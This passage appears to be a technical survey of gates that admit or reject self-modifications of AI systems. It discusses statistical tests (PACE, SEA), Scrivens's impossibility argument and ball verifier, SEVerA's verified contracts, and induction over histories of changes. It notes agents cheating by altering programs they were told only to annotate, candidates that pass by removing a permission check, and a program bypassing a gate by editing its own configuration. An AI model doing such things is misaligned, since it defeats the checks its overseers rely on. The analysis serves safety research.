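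The gambler starts with 1 unit and looks only at test items that exactly one of the two versions gets right. Before each such item, the gambler bets half the current wealth on the candidate. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the wealth does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The gate can therefore check after every item and admit the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20, without exceeding the 5% error limit.

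Eight wins in a row are enough, since $1.5^8 \approx 25.6$. Under the budget in the table, the threshold is $1/\alpha_k$, so the first test needs ten wins in a row and the hundredth needs 31. The required number of wins grows slowly, but small improvements are hard to detect. At a stake of one half, a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it, so the wealth tends to shrink unless the candidate wins more than 63% of the disagreements. A candidate that wins 60% of them is a real improvement but will probably fail. Smaller stakes lower the required win rate, but evidence then builds more slowly.

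Each candidate also needs a separate test. In the formulas of the first SGM paper, wealth carried over from one candidate to the next, so the wealth accumulated by a strong candidate could be enough to admit a worthless successor. The revised version resets wealth to 1 at the start of every test.

### PACE and its limit per decision

PACE (Paired Anytime-valid Commit Evaluation) applies the betting test to every candidate, with a stake of one half and a threshold of 20. ZayxShawn first tested it on a prompt containing a planted harmful instruction, whose removal was one large, known improvement. The keep-if-higher rule made 3 to 3.4 changes per run, of which 30% to 42% brought no gain. PACE made only the one real improvement in each of five runs and used about 18% fewer evaluations. At 1.5 billion parameters, both rules ended with the same accuracy gain, about 0.57. At 3 billion, PACE gained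 0.74 and the keep-if-higher rule 0.54. ZayxShawn attributes this difference to a few bad runs and considers it within the noise.

Five runs without a false admission are weak evidence of a low error rate, because the fixed-sample upper bound on that rate for five trials is 45%. PACE adopted almost nothing in the runs where no large improvement was available. But for two of the three models, ZayxShawn reports 0.3 adopted changes per run and a false rate of 33% over three runs. These figures are consistent with one worthless admission for each of the two models.

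The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, as ZayxShawn states. With 100 worthless candidates, it allows five false admissions on average and makes at least one very likely. ZayxShawn also tried a method that corrects for the number of tests, but at the strictest setting it was too conservative to detect the planted improvement. SGM's simulations also suggest that such corrections make real improvements easier to miss.

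A second weakness of PACE's guarantee is that the gate uses the same 40 problems throughout. The fair-game assumption can fail for a candidate that happens to suit those problems. ZayxShawn treats the effect of this reuse as an empirical question.

### SEA

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) proposes SEA, an architecture that keeps a language model fixed and lets an agent change the prompts, step limits and tools around it. One component, a gate, runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and computes a confidence sequence for the average difference in reward, a range that stays valid however often the gate checks it. The gate then reduces the lower end of the range in case the edit itself changes the conditions under which the agent works. It admits the edit if this adjusted lower end is no lower than a small negative tolerance.

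A test of this kind can pass a change that makes the system slightly worse. With a tolerance of one percentage point, 20 admitted changes could lower performance by up to 20 points without any of them counting as an error under the gate's definition. Wu and colleagues raise this problem for any rule that tolerates small losses.

SEA also needs an error budget for an unlimited number of edits. Sengupta found that an obvious choice, shares of $\alpha/(2k\ln^2(k+1))$, adds up to $1.69\,\alpha$, so a stated limit of 5% would really be about 8.5%. SEA replaces the 2 with 3.39, which brings the total to $\alpha$. The guarantee still depends on a constant that describes how strongly an edit shifts the agent's working conditions. The developer has to supply this constant, and no part of the system can estimate it with a guarantee of its own. Sengupta says that the safety of the combined system is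 unproved.

The experiments hardly test the edit gate. On 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the full system solved 34 with one model, compared with 29 for a control that had all the algorithms switched off. With another model, it solved 28, compared with 24. But Sengupta disabled the gate in these runs because a round took about 90 minutes with it and about 7 without it. In the one run that used the gate, it accepted no edits, so the agent ran in the control configuration throughout, yet it solved 36 tasks, seven more than the control. This suggests that chance alone can produce a larger difference than the reported gains.

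### Limits on useless changes and on unsafe ones

A candidate might solve more tasks because it removes a permission check. SGM and PACE would be correct, by their own definition, to admit it, because it does improve the measured score. Shrinking the error budget does not make this admission less likely, because the budget only limits the chance of adopting changes that fail to improve the score.

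To limit unsafe admissions, the developer has to apply the budget to a different test, one that treats the candidate as unsafe unless the evidence rules that out. Suppose an unsafe candidate is one that causes a violation in at least 1 of every 1,000 runs. A gate that admits only candidates with no violations in testing then needs about $\ln(1/\alpha_k)/0.001$ runs, or roughly 3,700 for the first candidate and 12,200 for the hundredth. With those numbers of runs, the probability of ever admitting an unsafe candidate is at most 5%, provided that the test runs resemble real use and the gate detects any violation that occurs.

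### Scrivens's impossibility argument

Scrivens argues that a large class of gates cannot provide such a guarantee and still let the system improve forever. The argument appears in a single-author preprint and seems to have no published reply.

Let $\delta_n$ be the probability that the gate admits an unsafe candidate at step $n$, and $\mathrm{TPR}_n$ the probability that it admits a safe one. Scrivens requires that

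$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\delta_n < \infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\mathrm{TPR}_n = \infty.$$

The second condition excludes a gate that rejects everything. The first is weaker than an error budget of 5% because it only requires the total to be finite. A total of 40 would satisfy it but leave only a tiny probability that no unsafe candidate ever gets through.

The theorem concerns gates that classify candidates by their features, such as their parameters or a summary of them. Let $P^+$ be the distribution of these features among safe candidates and $P^-$ the distribution among unsafe ones. The central premise is that the distributions overlap, meaning that if safe candidates sometimes have feature values in a given set, unsafe candidates sometimes do too. A classifier that never admits an unsafe candidate must therefore also reject every safe one.

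Scrivens makes this trade-off quantitative. Let $A$ be the set of feature values that the gate admits, and let $r$ be the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common a feature value is among safe candidates than among unsafe ones. For any $a > 1$, Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the integral of a product, gives

$$\mathrm{TPR} = \int_A r\,dP^- \;\le\; \left(\int r^a\,dP^-\right)^{1/a}\delta^{\,1-1/a} = C\,\delta^{\beta}, \qquad \beta = 1 - \frac{1}{a}.$$

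If $C$ is finite and constant over time, pushing $\delta$ toward zero also forces the true positive rate toward zero. For example, if $\delta_n$ falls as $1/n^2$ and $\beta$ is 3/4, then $\mathrm{TPR}_n$ must fall at least as fast as $1/n^{1.5}$, so its sum over $n$ is finite. The sum is also finite whenever $\delta_n$ falls at least as fast as $1/n^p$ for some $p$ above 1, if the two distributions are similar enough.

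Scrivens acknowledges an exception. When $\delta_n$ falls as $1/(n\ln^2 n)$, the sum of $\delta_n$ is finite but the sum of $\delta_n^\beta$ is not, and the best possible classifier may meet both conditions. The preprint treats such schedules as edge cases, but SEA's error budget shrinks at exactly this rate.

For a finite number of decisions, Scrivens instead calculates a ceiling on the sum of any classifier's true positive rates. If the features of safe and unsafe candidates follow two bell curves whose centers are one standard deviation apart, the ceiling is 87 over a million decisions with a total risk of 1. Even if all million candidates were safe, the gate would admit only about 87 of them. The same formula gives about 2,950 for curves two standard deviations apart and 597,000 for five.

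The overlap premise also depends on the features. Scrivens proposes instead a gate that admits any candidate whose parameters lie within a provably safe distance of the current ones. If such a distance exists and safe candidates fall within it, the premise fails for any gate that measures this distance. Whether the theorem limits a gate therefore depends more on what the gate measures than on whether it is called a classifier.

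### The experiment with eighteen classifiers

In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) tested the argument on a 240-parameter neural network that steers a simulated robot around three obstacles. Candidates were random changes to the parameters, and a simulator supplied the safety labels.

Three of the gates ran for 500 steps. A fixed neural network accumulated a total $\delta$ of 183.6. A network retrained every 50 steps reached 13.5 but rejected everything after step 42. The third gate, which adjusted its safety boundary as it went, reached 45.2. The other fifteen configurations combined standard classifiers with three sets of features and had totals between 49 and 89. Two of these were deep networks that classified their training examples perfectly but still had totals of 52 and 57.

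Scrivens counts all eighteen as failures of the two conditions. But a finite run cannot show whether an infinite sum converges, and most of these classifiers had no mechanism for becoming stricter over time. A classifier with a constant error rate fails the first condition because its errors add up without limit, which can be shown without the theorem. In another test, on artificial data with wider separation, the best classifier still admitted 18.5% of unsafe candidates for the same reason. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary classifiers make poor long-term gates on this task, but it provides little evidence about a gate that follows an error budget.

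In a more informative comparison in the same paper, Scrivens tested three gates based on methods for safe reinforcement learning. These gates simulate a candidate's behavior before admitting or rejecting it. All three admitted unsafe candidates when they used partial simulations. When they had full use of the simulator that supplied the labels, two admitted no unsafe candidates and still accepted safe ones, while the third still made errors. Scrivens discounts the two successes because those gates in effect use the source of the labels and require far more computation than a classifier.

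### Gates that gather fresh evidence

Those two gates raise the question of whether the theorem covers a gate that runs new tests on every candidate. Scrivens argues that the theorem still applies to adaptive gates, because learning from past decisions only changes which trade-off between $\delta$ and the true positive rate a gate selects. This is correct if the information about each candidate stays the same, but more test runs improve the trade-off itself.

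If the gate always performs the same number of runs, their results are additional features, and the theorem applies whenever its premises hold for them. But the clean-record gate described above performs more runs at each successive step, so its evidence separates safe from unsafe candidates increasingly well. As a result, $C$ grows without limit and the argument no longer holds. Scrivens's extension to changing distributions also requires the difference between them to stay bounded.

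A calculation confirms that such a gate can meet both conditions. Suppose that unsafe candidates cause a violation in at least 1 of 1,000 runs and safe ones in at most 1 of 10,000. The gate is built so that the sum of the $\delta_n$ is at most 0.05. A safe candidate that causes a violation in 1 of 10,000 runs passes the first test with probability 69% and the hundredth with probability 29%. The probability of passing the $k$th test falls roughly as $k^{-0.2}$, slowly enough for the sum of these probabilities to be infinite. Over a million decisions the sum is about 58,000, compared with Scrivens's ceiling of 87 at twenty times the total risk.

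Wu and colleagues, who do not cite Scrivens, prove a related limit for gates with a cap on the evidence. If each test uses at most $N$ win-or-lose observations and the shares of the budget have a finite sum, the gate almost surely stops admitting candidates eventually. This result also covers slow schedules like SEA's. However, the limit on the expected number of admissions is $2^N$ times the budget, which for $N = 512$ is too large to matter to any real system.

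A gate with no limit on testing can avoid the impossibility result, and the number of runs it needs for each decision grows only with the logarithm of the number of decisions. This requires a gap between the violation rates of safe and unsafe candidates, and the lower the smallest rate that counts as unsafe, the more runs the gate needs. For the function with one bad input among $2^{32}$, the first test alone would need about 15.8 billion random runs without a violation.

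## Proving that the gate admits only safe candidates

Instead of running a function on billions of random inputs, a gate could require a proof that it leaves the access controls on for every input. No such proof exists for the function with one bad input among $2^{32}$, so the gate would reject it.

### Soundness and completeness

A gate $g$ is sound if

$$\text{for every candidate } c:\quad g(c) = \text{admit} \;\Longrightarrow\; c \text{ is safe}.$$

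By definition, a sound gate admits only safe candidates, so its false-admit rate $\delta$ is zero. This holds for every source of candidates, even a proposer that studies the gate and looks for weaknesses.

A gate is sound if it admits only safe candidates, and complete if it admits every safe candidate, which makes its true positive rate 1. A gate can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by admitting everything, but neither approach achieves both. Rice's theorem shows that no gate can always reach a decision and be both sound and complete for a nontrivial property of what arbitrary programs compute. Designers who insist on soundness therefore accept that the gate will reject some safe candidates because it cannot prove them safe.

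### A safe distance around the current system

The ball verifier, which Scrivens proposes as an alternative to classifiers, is a simple example of a sound gate. It treats the system's parameters as a point $\theta$ in space and starts from a point $\theta_0$ that a full simulation has found to be safe. Suppose a safety score $s$ is positive whenever the system is safe. The gate needs two numbers. The margin $m = s(\theta_0)$ is the current score, and $L$, the Lipschitz constant, limits how fast the score can change with distance:

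$$|s(\theta) - s(\theta_0)| \le L\,\lVert\theta - \theta_0\rVert.$$

The gate admits $\theta$ if its distance from $\theta_0$ is less than $m/L$. The score of an admitted candidate then satisfies

$$s(\theta) \;\ge\; m - L\,\lVert\theta - \theta_0\rVert \;>\; m - L\cdot\frac{m}{L} = 0,$$

so the candidate is safe. Since the gate only measures a distance, it needs no simulation of the candidate.

With $L = 40$ and $m = 2$, the radius is $2/40 = 0.05$. A candidate at distance 0.045 can change the score by at most $40 \times 0.045 = 1.8$, which leaves a score of at least 0.2. If the developer has underestimated $L$ and the true value is 60, the same candidate can lower the score by 2.7, from 2 to −0.7, and be unsafe, but the gate still admits it. The correct radius is $2/60 \approx 0.033$, so the proof doesn't guarantee safety for candidates at distances between 0.033 and 0.05.

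In the simulated-robot experiments, the score is the robot's smallest distance from an obstacle over 100 fixed journeys, so "safe" means safe on those journeys. For one controller with 240 parameters, Scrivens found a margin of 0.326 and set $L$ to 44.57, which gives a radius of 0.0073. The gate admitted all 500 candidates in a test, and none was unsafe. The gate took about 0.01 milliseconds per decision, compared with 410 for the simulation.

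These candidates were about 30 times smaller than the random changes the classifiers had to judge. At the classifiers' scale, a typical candidate lies about 0.155 from the current parameters, or 21 times the ball's radius. By Scrivens's figures, the ball verifier would admit fewer than one in a million of those candidates, making it almost equivalent to a gate that rejects everything. The comparison still shows that a sound gate can admit useful changes, but only if the proposer takes much smaller steps.

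### Proved and estimated values of L

The value of $L$, 44.57, is an estimate. Scrivens tried 300 changes to the parameters, took the steepest response and multiplied it by 2.5 as a safety margin. A theorem guarantees that admitted candidates are safe if $L$ is large enough, but the experiment does not prove that it is, so its result of zero false admits depends on the estimate.

An unconditional zero needs an upper bound on $L$ derived from the equations of the system. Scrivens reports such analytic bounds for seven robot controllers with 84 to 17,408 parameters, and they are far more cautious than the sampled values:

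| Parameters | Margin | Sampled $L$ | Radius from sampled $L$ | Analytic $L$ | Radius from analytic $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 0.481 | 7.64 | 0.063 | 53.6 | 0.0090 |
| 240 | 0.292 | 11.16 | 0.026 | 141.1 | 0.0021 |
| 2,688 | 0.316 | 9.12 | 0.035 | 1,849 | 0.00017 |
| 17,408 | 0.203 | 8.50 | 0.024 | 6,533 | 0.00003 |

For the largest controller, the analytic radius is nearly 770 times smaller than the sampled one. Scrivens also lists how large a random change can be while the gate still admits a fair share of candidates, but those sizes correspond to the sampled radius. At 17,408 parameters, a change of the listed size typically has length 0.024, and a gate that used the analytic radius would reject it. So the unconditional guarantee of zero false admits applies to a gate that uses the analytic radius, while the listed sizes are for a gate that uses the sampled one.

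Even the analytic bounds may need another step to cover the whole ball. They come from equations for how the robot's path responds to very small changes at the current parameters. A proof for the whole ball needs a limit on that response at every point inside it, and Scrivens's appendix does not show how the equations provide that limit.

The theory paper's largest test with zero false admits used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. Scrivens froze the model and trained 147,456 added parameters. A candidate counted as safe if it kept perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, below twice its starting value of 16.3. All 50 candidates sampled inside the ball were safe, and the reported true positive rate was 0.352. Of 100 candidates outside the ball, 92 were also safe, so the gate rejects many safe candidates.

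This test record is weak evidence because it contains only eight unsafe candidates. Rejecting all eight would give a 95% upper bound of 31% on $\delta$. The claim that $\delta = 0$ has to come from the theorem, which assumes an $L$ of 0.168, a value Scrivens estimated from 100 random directions and multiplied by 5.

Random directions can badly underestimate $L$ in a space of 147,456 dimensions. Suppose perplexity rises steeply in one direction and is flat in every direction perpendicular to it. The slope along a typical random direction would be about 1/384 of the steepest slope, since 384 is the square root of 147,456. The largest slope among 100 random directions would be about 1/140 of the steepest, so the estimate would be nearly 30 times too low even after multiplying by 5.

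This ball has some room for error. The formula $m/L$ gives a radius of about 97, but Scrivens capped it at 2.53, half the length of the parameter vector. To prove the smaller ball safe, someone would have to show that $L$ is at most about 6.4 inside it, which is 38 times the estimate. Scrivens derives a formula for such constants in transformers such as GPT-2, but describes computing a usable value at this scale as an open problem.

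None of these is a machine-checked proof. Scrivens gives ordinary written arguments, and the one for the ball is a few lines long. Translating it into Lean would be easy but would add little, because the doubtful part is the value of $L$. A proof kernel would accept "if $L$ is at most 40, every candidate within 0.05 is safe" even if the true value of $L$ were 60.

### Moving the ball

A fixed ball limits how far the system can ever change, so Scrivens moves the center to an admitted candidate and builds a new ball around it. This procedure, called ball chaining, requires a new margin and a new value of $L$ for each new ball.

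In the earlier example with $L = 40$ and $m = 2$, if the system admits a candidate at distance 0.03, the old proof guarantees only that the new score is at least $2 - 1.2 = 0.8$. A ball based on that figure would have radius 0.02 and lie entirely inside the old one, so moving the center would gain nothing. If a fresh simulation measures the score at 1.9 and $L$ is still 40, the new radius is 0.0475, and most of that radius in the direction of the move lies outside the old ball. The computationally intensive simulation therefore runs once per move instead of once per candidate.

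The center could move after every admission, but Scrivens moved it to the best-performing admitted candidate after each batch of 40 or 50 proposals. In the obstacle-avoidance task, ten moves improved performance by about 10%, with no false admits in five runs. But in one run the margin fell from 0.357 to 0.050 because better routes passed closer to the obstacles. In another task, where a simulated arm reached for a target, the margin grew from 2.88 to 5.61 as the arm improved.

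A shrinking margin can stop real progress. If each radius were half the previous one, the system could never move more than twice the first radius from its starting point. The proposer could still make ever smaller changes, and the gate could admit them all. The sum of the true positive rates would then be infinite, as Scrivens requires, even though the system had almost stopped changing.

Scrivens also applied chaining to 200 training steps of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7.6-billion-parameter language model, again with an estimated $L$. The ball admitted 158 steps. The other 42 each required a check on ten adversarial prompts, and the model passed every check. In a repeat with 50 prompts, the model failed 20 of 49 checks, and the final version scored 0.98, which counted as unsafe. The first run calculated its radius from a margin of 1.0, but if a score of 0.98 is already unsafe, a model with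 a perfect score is much closer to the boundary than that margin implies.

### Proofs that survive retraining

The ball verifier has to limit how a change in parameters affects behavior. *SEVerA* (Self-Evolving Verified Agents; Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does not need to, because it proves constraints that hold whatever the parameters are. In SEVerA, one language model, the planner, writes programs for agents, and these programs call other models that training may later modify.

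The planner cannot call a model directly. It has to wrap each call in a guard with a contract, a formal condition that the output must meet. The guarded call works as follows:

1. A short program writes the prompt, and the model produces an output.
2. A checker tests the output against the contract. If the output passes, the call returns it.
3. If it fails, the guard adds the failed conditions to the prompt and tries again, up to five times in the experiments.
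4. If every attempt fails, the call returns the result of a fallback, an ordinary program that a verifier has already proved to satisfy the contract.

Every returned output has either passed the checker or come from the fallback. The contract holds in both cases, even if training has ruined the model. The planner writes the agent in Dafny, a programming language whose built-in verifier uses the contracts to try to prove that the whole program meets the user's specification. The gate admits the program only if the proof succeeds within a time limit.

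One task was to recover a formula from noisy data. The user required its value to be at least $x^{0.8}$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, and at least $\sqrt{x}$ for larger $x$. The planner's first program computed $ax + b$, with $a$ and $b$ supplied by guarded calls to a small neural network and limited to values between 0 and 1. It failed verification because $a = b = 0$ would violate the specification. A second program computed $ax^d$, with $a$ between 1 and 1.5 and $d$ between 0.5 and 0.8. Any values in those ranges satisfy the specification, so the verifier needed no facts about the network. Training then produced $a = 1.11$ and $d = 0.503$, very close to the true formula, $\sqrt{1.23x}$.

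In this design, Dafny checks each agent program by machine, while the general theorem about guarded calls has a written proof. The theorem assumes that the user's axioms, which are statements about the functions the program may call, are true. The experiments also assume that Dafny correctly translates the verified program into Python.

In another task, the agent received a Dafny program and had to add annotations that would let the verifier prove it correct. Agents sometimes cheat by changing the program itself, so the specification required the output to match the original apart from annotations. On the benchmark HumanEvalDafny, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke this rule in 8.1% of cases when used alone. SEVerA broke it in 5.1% with its constraints switched off, and the full system never broke it. The full system also solved 97.0% of the tasks, compared with 86.9% for the best baseline. On DafnyBench,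 a larger collection, it again had no violations and solved 89.1%, compared with 81.6%.

The fallback for this task returns the original program, which always satisfies the rule but rarely solves the task. On HumanEvalDafny, the fallback supplied only 5.1% of outputs. If it had supplied most of them, SEVerA would have resembled a gate that rejects everything. Banerjee and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the search for programs, since a planner that cannot use shortcuts has to find better strategies.

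### Two zeros from the same checker

The benchmark τ²-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. An agent has to resolve requests by calling tools, for example to issue a refund, while following the company's policy. Banerjee and colleagues compared SEVerA with Agent-C, an existing system that checks each tool call against formal rules before the call runs. All the agents in the comparison used the small language model Qwen3-8B:

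| Agent | Shop: violations | Shop: solved | Airline: violations | Airline: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 76.3% | 11.3% | 68.4% | 13.2% |
| SEVerA without constraints | 10.3% | 49.4% | 25.5% | 44.7% |
| Agent-C | 0% | 42.2% | 0% | 39.4% |
| SEVerA | 0% | 53.6% | 0% | 52.6% |

Agent-C gets its zero through enforcement, using a checker that tests whether the policy allows the next call, given the calls made so far. SEVerA uses the same checker inside its guarded calls, but its zero also depends on a proof that any list of actions the agent program returns will pass that checker. If the model proposes nothing acceptable, the agent can hand the customer over to a person. In the proof, it is an axiom that the checker always accepts this action.

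A runtime checker that blocks every forbidden call before it runs also works on unseen inputs, provided that no call can bypass it. Banerjee and colleagues' claim that runtime methods like Agent-C cannot guarantee safety on such inputs therefore seems too strong. SEVerA's proof is valuable because it rules out a bypass within the agent program and shows that a permitted action is always available. For Agent-C, the same assurance would have to come from how its developers built the runtime.

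The measured violation rates of 0% cannot establish which assurance is better. Excluding the training and example tasks leaves 97 shop tasks and 38 airline tasks. If these were independent trials, observing no violations would give 95% upper confidence bounds on the violation rate per task of 3.0% for shop tasks and 7.6% for airline tasks, for either system. Agent-C's checker also defines what counts as a violation. If it wrongly allowed a refund, both agents could issue that refund and still have a measured violation rate of 0%.

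The difference in usefulness is clearer, though the samples are small. SEVerA's lead in the airline test is about five tasks. It used its fallback for 15.6% of final outputs in the shop test and 21.6% in the airline test, and the fallback alone would have solved only about 5% of tasks.

### Testing the assumptions of a theorem

A theorem about a gate guarantees that it admits nothing unsafe if certain assumptions hold. Because the deduction is valid, a single false admit shows that an assumption is wrong, though trials without false admits do not strengthen the deduction. When Scrivens added obstacles to the reaching task, four of five runs had no false admits, but the fifth had six in 400 checks. The margin or the value of $L$ must have been wrong in that run, most likely $L$, which came from sampling.

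The four clean runs provide much weaker evidence about their own values of $L$, since a run can stay clean even when $L$ is too low. In the GPT-2 experiment, the smallest margin among the 50 candidates inside the ball was 16.26, compared with 16.31 at the center. No candidate came near the limit, so the test would probably also have been clean for many wrong values of $L$.

Recording how far the score moves is more informative than counting unsafe candidates. Suppose the developer assumes that $L = 40$ and tests a candidate at distance 0.04, where the score falls from 2 to 0.1. The candidate is safe, so the number of false admits stays at zero. But the score fell at a rate of $1.9 / 0.04 = 47.5$ per unit of distance, which proves that 40 is too low. The developer can then shrink the ball before the gate admits anything unsafe. The developer should search for the steepest directions to find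 such cases, since random ones will usually miss them.

The assumptions behind SEVerA's proofs need different tests. A developer can submit the handover action to Agent-C's checker at many points in recorded conversations, and a single rejection would refute the axiom. Running the Dafny program and its Python translation on the same inputs could expose translation errors. But to find out whether the checker permits refunds that the company forbids, the developer needs verdicts from someone who reads the policy independently of the checker.

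## From one safe change to every reachable state

If a sound gate defines safety relative to the current version, a long series of correct admissions can still leave the system unsafe, because each admission changes the standard the next candidate must meet.

### Eight small increases

Suppose a program uses 100 MB of memory on a machine that can spare 200 MB. The gate requires a proof that each candidate uses at most 10% more memory than the current version. All the proofs are correct, and each admitted candidate uses the full allowance:

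| Admitted changes | Memory use |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 MB |
| 1 | 110 MB |
| 4 | 146 MB |
| 7 | 195 MB |
| 8 | 214 MB |
| 25 | 1,083 MB |

After eight changes, memory use has grown by a factor of $1.1^8 \approx 2.14$, and the program no longer fits on the machine. Yet the gate has made no errors by its own definition. Testing a million candidates one at a time would show no false admits, and a machine-checked proof of the gate's soundness would also be correct.

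The rule fails because a 10% limit on each change does not limit the total increase. If version B uses 10% more memory than A, and C uses 10% more than B, then C uses 21% more than A. A gate that allowed no increase at any step would keep the program at or below 100 MB, but it would reject every improvement that needs extra memory.

A gate could instead hold every candidate to a fixed limit of 200 MB. The first seven changes would still pass. After that, the gate would admit only candidates that add about 5 MB or less, until a later candidate frees some memory.

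The gate can also keep comparing each candidate with the current version but shrink the allowance with each change, as an error budget does. If the $k$-th change may increase memory use by at most a fraction $0.69/(k(k+1))$, the fractions never sum to more than 0.69, and total growth stays below a factor of $e^{0.69} \approx 1.99$. The first change may then add 34.5%, but the tenth only 0.6%. The fixed limit admits everything this schedule admits and more, but it requires the gate to establish a candidate's total memory use, which may be harder to prove than a difference from the current version.

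### The induction argument

A proof that covers the whole history has four parts. Let $s_0$ be the starting state, let $s \to s'$ mean that the system can move from $s$ to $s'$ in one step, and let $\mathrm{Inv}$ be the proposed invariant.

1. The starting state satisfies the invariant: $\mathrm{Inv}(s_0)$.
2. Every allowed step preserves it: if $\mathrm{Inv}(s)$ and $s \to s'$, then $\mathrm{Inv}(s')$.
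3. The invariant implies safety: if $\mathrm{Inv}(s)$, then $\mathrm{Safe}(s)$.
4. No modification bypasses the gate, so the steps in part 2 include every way the system can change.

Parts 1 and 2 imply by induction that the invariant holds in every reachable state, and part 3 implies that those states are safe. Part 4 ensures that the mathematical steps match what the real system can do.

Part 2 asks more of a gate than soundness for single candidates, whose definition mentions only the candidate $c$. Write $s[c]$ for the state that results from installing $c$ in state $s$. The gate now has to guarantee, for every state and every candidate, that

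$$\mathrm{Inv}(s) \;\text{ and }\; g(s,c) = \text{admit} \;\Longrightarrow\; \mathrm{Inv}(s[c]).$$

Here $s$ must be the state at the moment of installation. Suppose the 100 MB program has a 200 MB limit, and two candidates would each add 60 MB. Either one alone brings the total to 160 MB, which is within the limit. But if the gate checks both against the 100 MB version and then installs both, the program uses 220 MB.

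Trying to write the proof shows the flaw in the 10% rule. If the invariant is "at most 200 MB", part 2 fails, because a program that uses 195 MB satisfies the invariant but may grow to 214.5 MB in one step. A higher limit $B$ also fails, since a program that uses exactly $B$ may grow to $1.1B$.

Steps also include ordinary operation. A new version might use 150 MB when it starts and 230 MB when it serves its largest request. It satisfies the limit just after installation, but a later request breaks the limit without any further modification. The invariant therefore has to limit the current version's peak memory use on any possible request, and the gate has to check that peak. Part 4 fails if the program can freely edit the configuration file that sets its buffer size, because it can then raise its memory use without submitting a candidate.

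### Beliefs and axioms

*reviser*, a small project in Lean, applies this induction to a list of beliefs. Each belief is a simple statement or its negation, and the invariant is that the list is consistent, meaning it never contains both a statement and its negation. A candidate is a procedure for changing the list, together with proofs that the procedure satisfies certain postulates of rational belief change. One postulate for revision requires the new list to be consistent. The starting list is consistent and every step preserves consistency, so every later list is consistent.

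In the project's example, the system learns $a$, then $b$, then not-$a$. The last revision removes $a$ and leaves $b$ and not-$a$. The invariant still holds, because an invariant need not require the system to keep earlier content.

The project also contains a "pessimistic" procedure that satisfies all the postulates for a single revision but behaves badly over a sequence. It adds a new belief if nothing contradicts it, and otherwise discards every old belief and keeps only the new one. Suppose the system believes $b$. If it learns not-$a$, it ends with $b$ and not-$a$. If it first learns $a$ and then not-$a$, it loses $b$ too, although neither revision concerned $b$. An additional postulate by Darwiche and Pearl requires both routes to end with the same beliefs, and a Lean proof shows that the procedure violates it. To prevent such losses, a developer would have to add a condition about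 sequences to the gate.

In *climber*, a related project, the candidates are new axioms for a small logical theory. If a gate checked only that each new axiom was consistent with the original theory, it could admit "$p$" and later "$p$ implies a falsehood". Together, these axioms prove the falsehood.

*climber* avoids this by requiring a Lean proof that every instance of a new axiom is true under one fixed interpretation. The rules of inference preserve truth, so by induction over derivations, everything the extended theory proves is true, no matter how many admitted axioms it combines. The gate still lets the theory prove new theorems. Language-model proposers have typically added classical laws such as Peirce's law, $((p \to q) \to p) \to p$, which a separate Lean proof shows the original theory could not derive.

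### Reasonable reflection

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) makes the distinction between single steps and histories part of a general design for self-modifying systems. Reflection is a system's ability to inspect and modify itself. Since the 1980s, researchers have built reflective programming languages in which a program can change the interpreter that runs it. These languages were elegant but hard to reason about. Wand showed in 1998 that, in one such setting, two expressions are interchangeable only if they differ at most in the names of their bound variables. Even "1 + 1" and "2" are not interchangeable there, because a program can inspect an expression as well as its value.

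Amin argues that reflection was hard to govern because checking was infeasible. She says this has changed because proof checkers are now practical for large systems and language models can propose modifications along with the proofs a checker needs. She uses the term "reasonable reflection" for a system that permits arbitrary changes to its own interpreter as long as an independent proof kernel accepts the evidence. Users need to trust only the kernel, so the proposer can be unreliable.

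Amin separates the *policy*, the criterion each admitted modification must satisfy, from the *guarantee*, the global property that holds across any sequence of admitted modifications. In the memory example, the policy is "at most 10% more than the current version" and the desired guarantee is "at most 200 MB". Enforcing that policy, however carefully, doesn't ensure the guarantee. In her main example, the policy requires each modification to be a conservative extension, and the guarantee is that the whole system is always a conservative extension of the original.

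A conservative extension is a change that adds behavior and leaves every result the old system produced unchanged. If $f$ is the old rule for carrying out calls and $f'$ the new one, then

$$\text{for every call } x \text{ and value } v:\quad f(x) = v \;\Longrightarrow\; f'(x) = v.$$

Unlike the 10% rule, this relation is transitive. If $f'$ preserves every result of $f$, and $f''$ preserves every result of $f'$, then $f''$ preserves every result of $f$. By the same reasoning, a thousand such changes still preserve every result of $f$.

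### The interpreter that learns to multiply

Amin's example uses Lisp notation, in which the first item in parentheses is the operator and the rest are its arguments, so `(+ 1 2)` evaluates to 3. The expression `(2 3 4)` applies 2 to 3 and 4, which normally fails because 2 is not a function.

The interpreter has several levels. The user's program runs at level 0, and the interpreter that runs it is at level 1. One component of that interpreter, `base-apply`, decides what happens when a program applies an operator to arguments. At level 1, `base-apply` is ordinary data that a program can replace. The command `(em ...)` runs code one level up, so a level 0 program can use it to submit a new `base-apply`. Level 2 relates to level 1 in the same way, and so on upward, which is why Amin calls the system a tower.

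The proposed replacement, `multn`, checks whether the operator is a number. If so, it multiplies the operator by all the arguments. Otherwise, it passes the call to the original function. Once `multn` is installed, `(2 3 4)` evaluates to $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$, and `(+ 1 2)` still evaluates to 3.

The proof that `multn` is a conservative extension covers infinitely many calls with two cases. If the operator is a number, the original function fails, so there is no earlier result to preserve. If the operator is anything else, the original function handles the call, so the result is unchanged.

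A wrapper that doubles every numeric result would change `(+ 1 2)` from 3 to 6. Because of this counterexample, there is no valid proof that the wrapper is a conservative extension, so the gate rejects it. The gate would also reject a wrapper that doubled only one rare result, which a large test could miss.

The definition protects only calls that used to succeed. Suppose an interpreter stops with an error whenever a program tries to delete a protected file. A new rule that deletes the file is still a conservative extension, because the old call produced no result. `multn` also turns an error into a result, though a harmless one. If safety depends on certain calls failing, the policy has to protect those failures separately. The definition also ignores memory and running time, so all eight changes in the memory example could satisfy it.

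### What *lean-grey* proves

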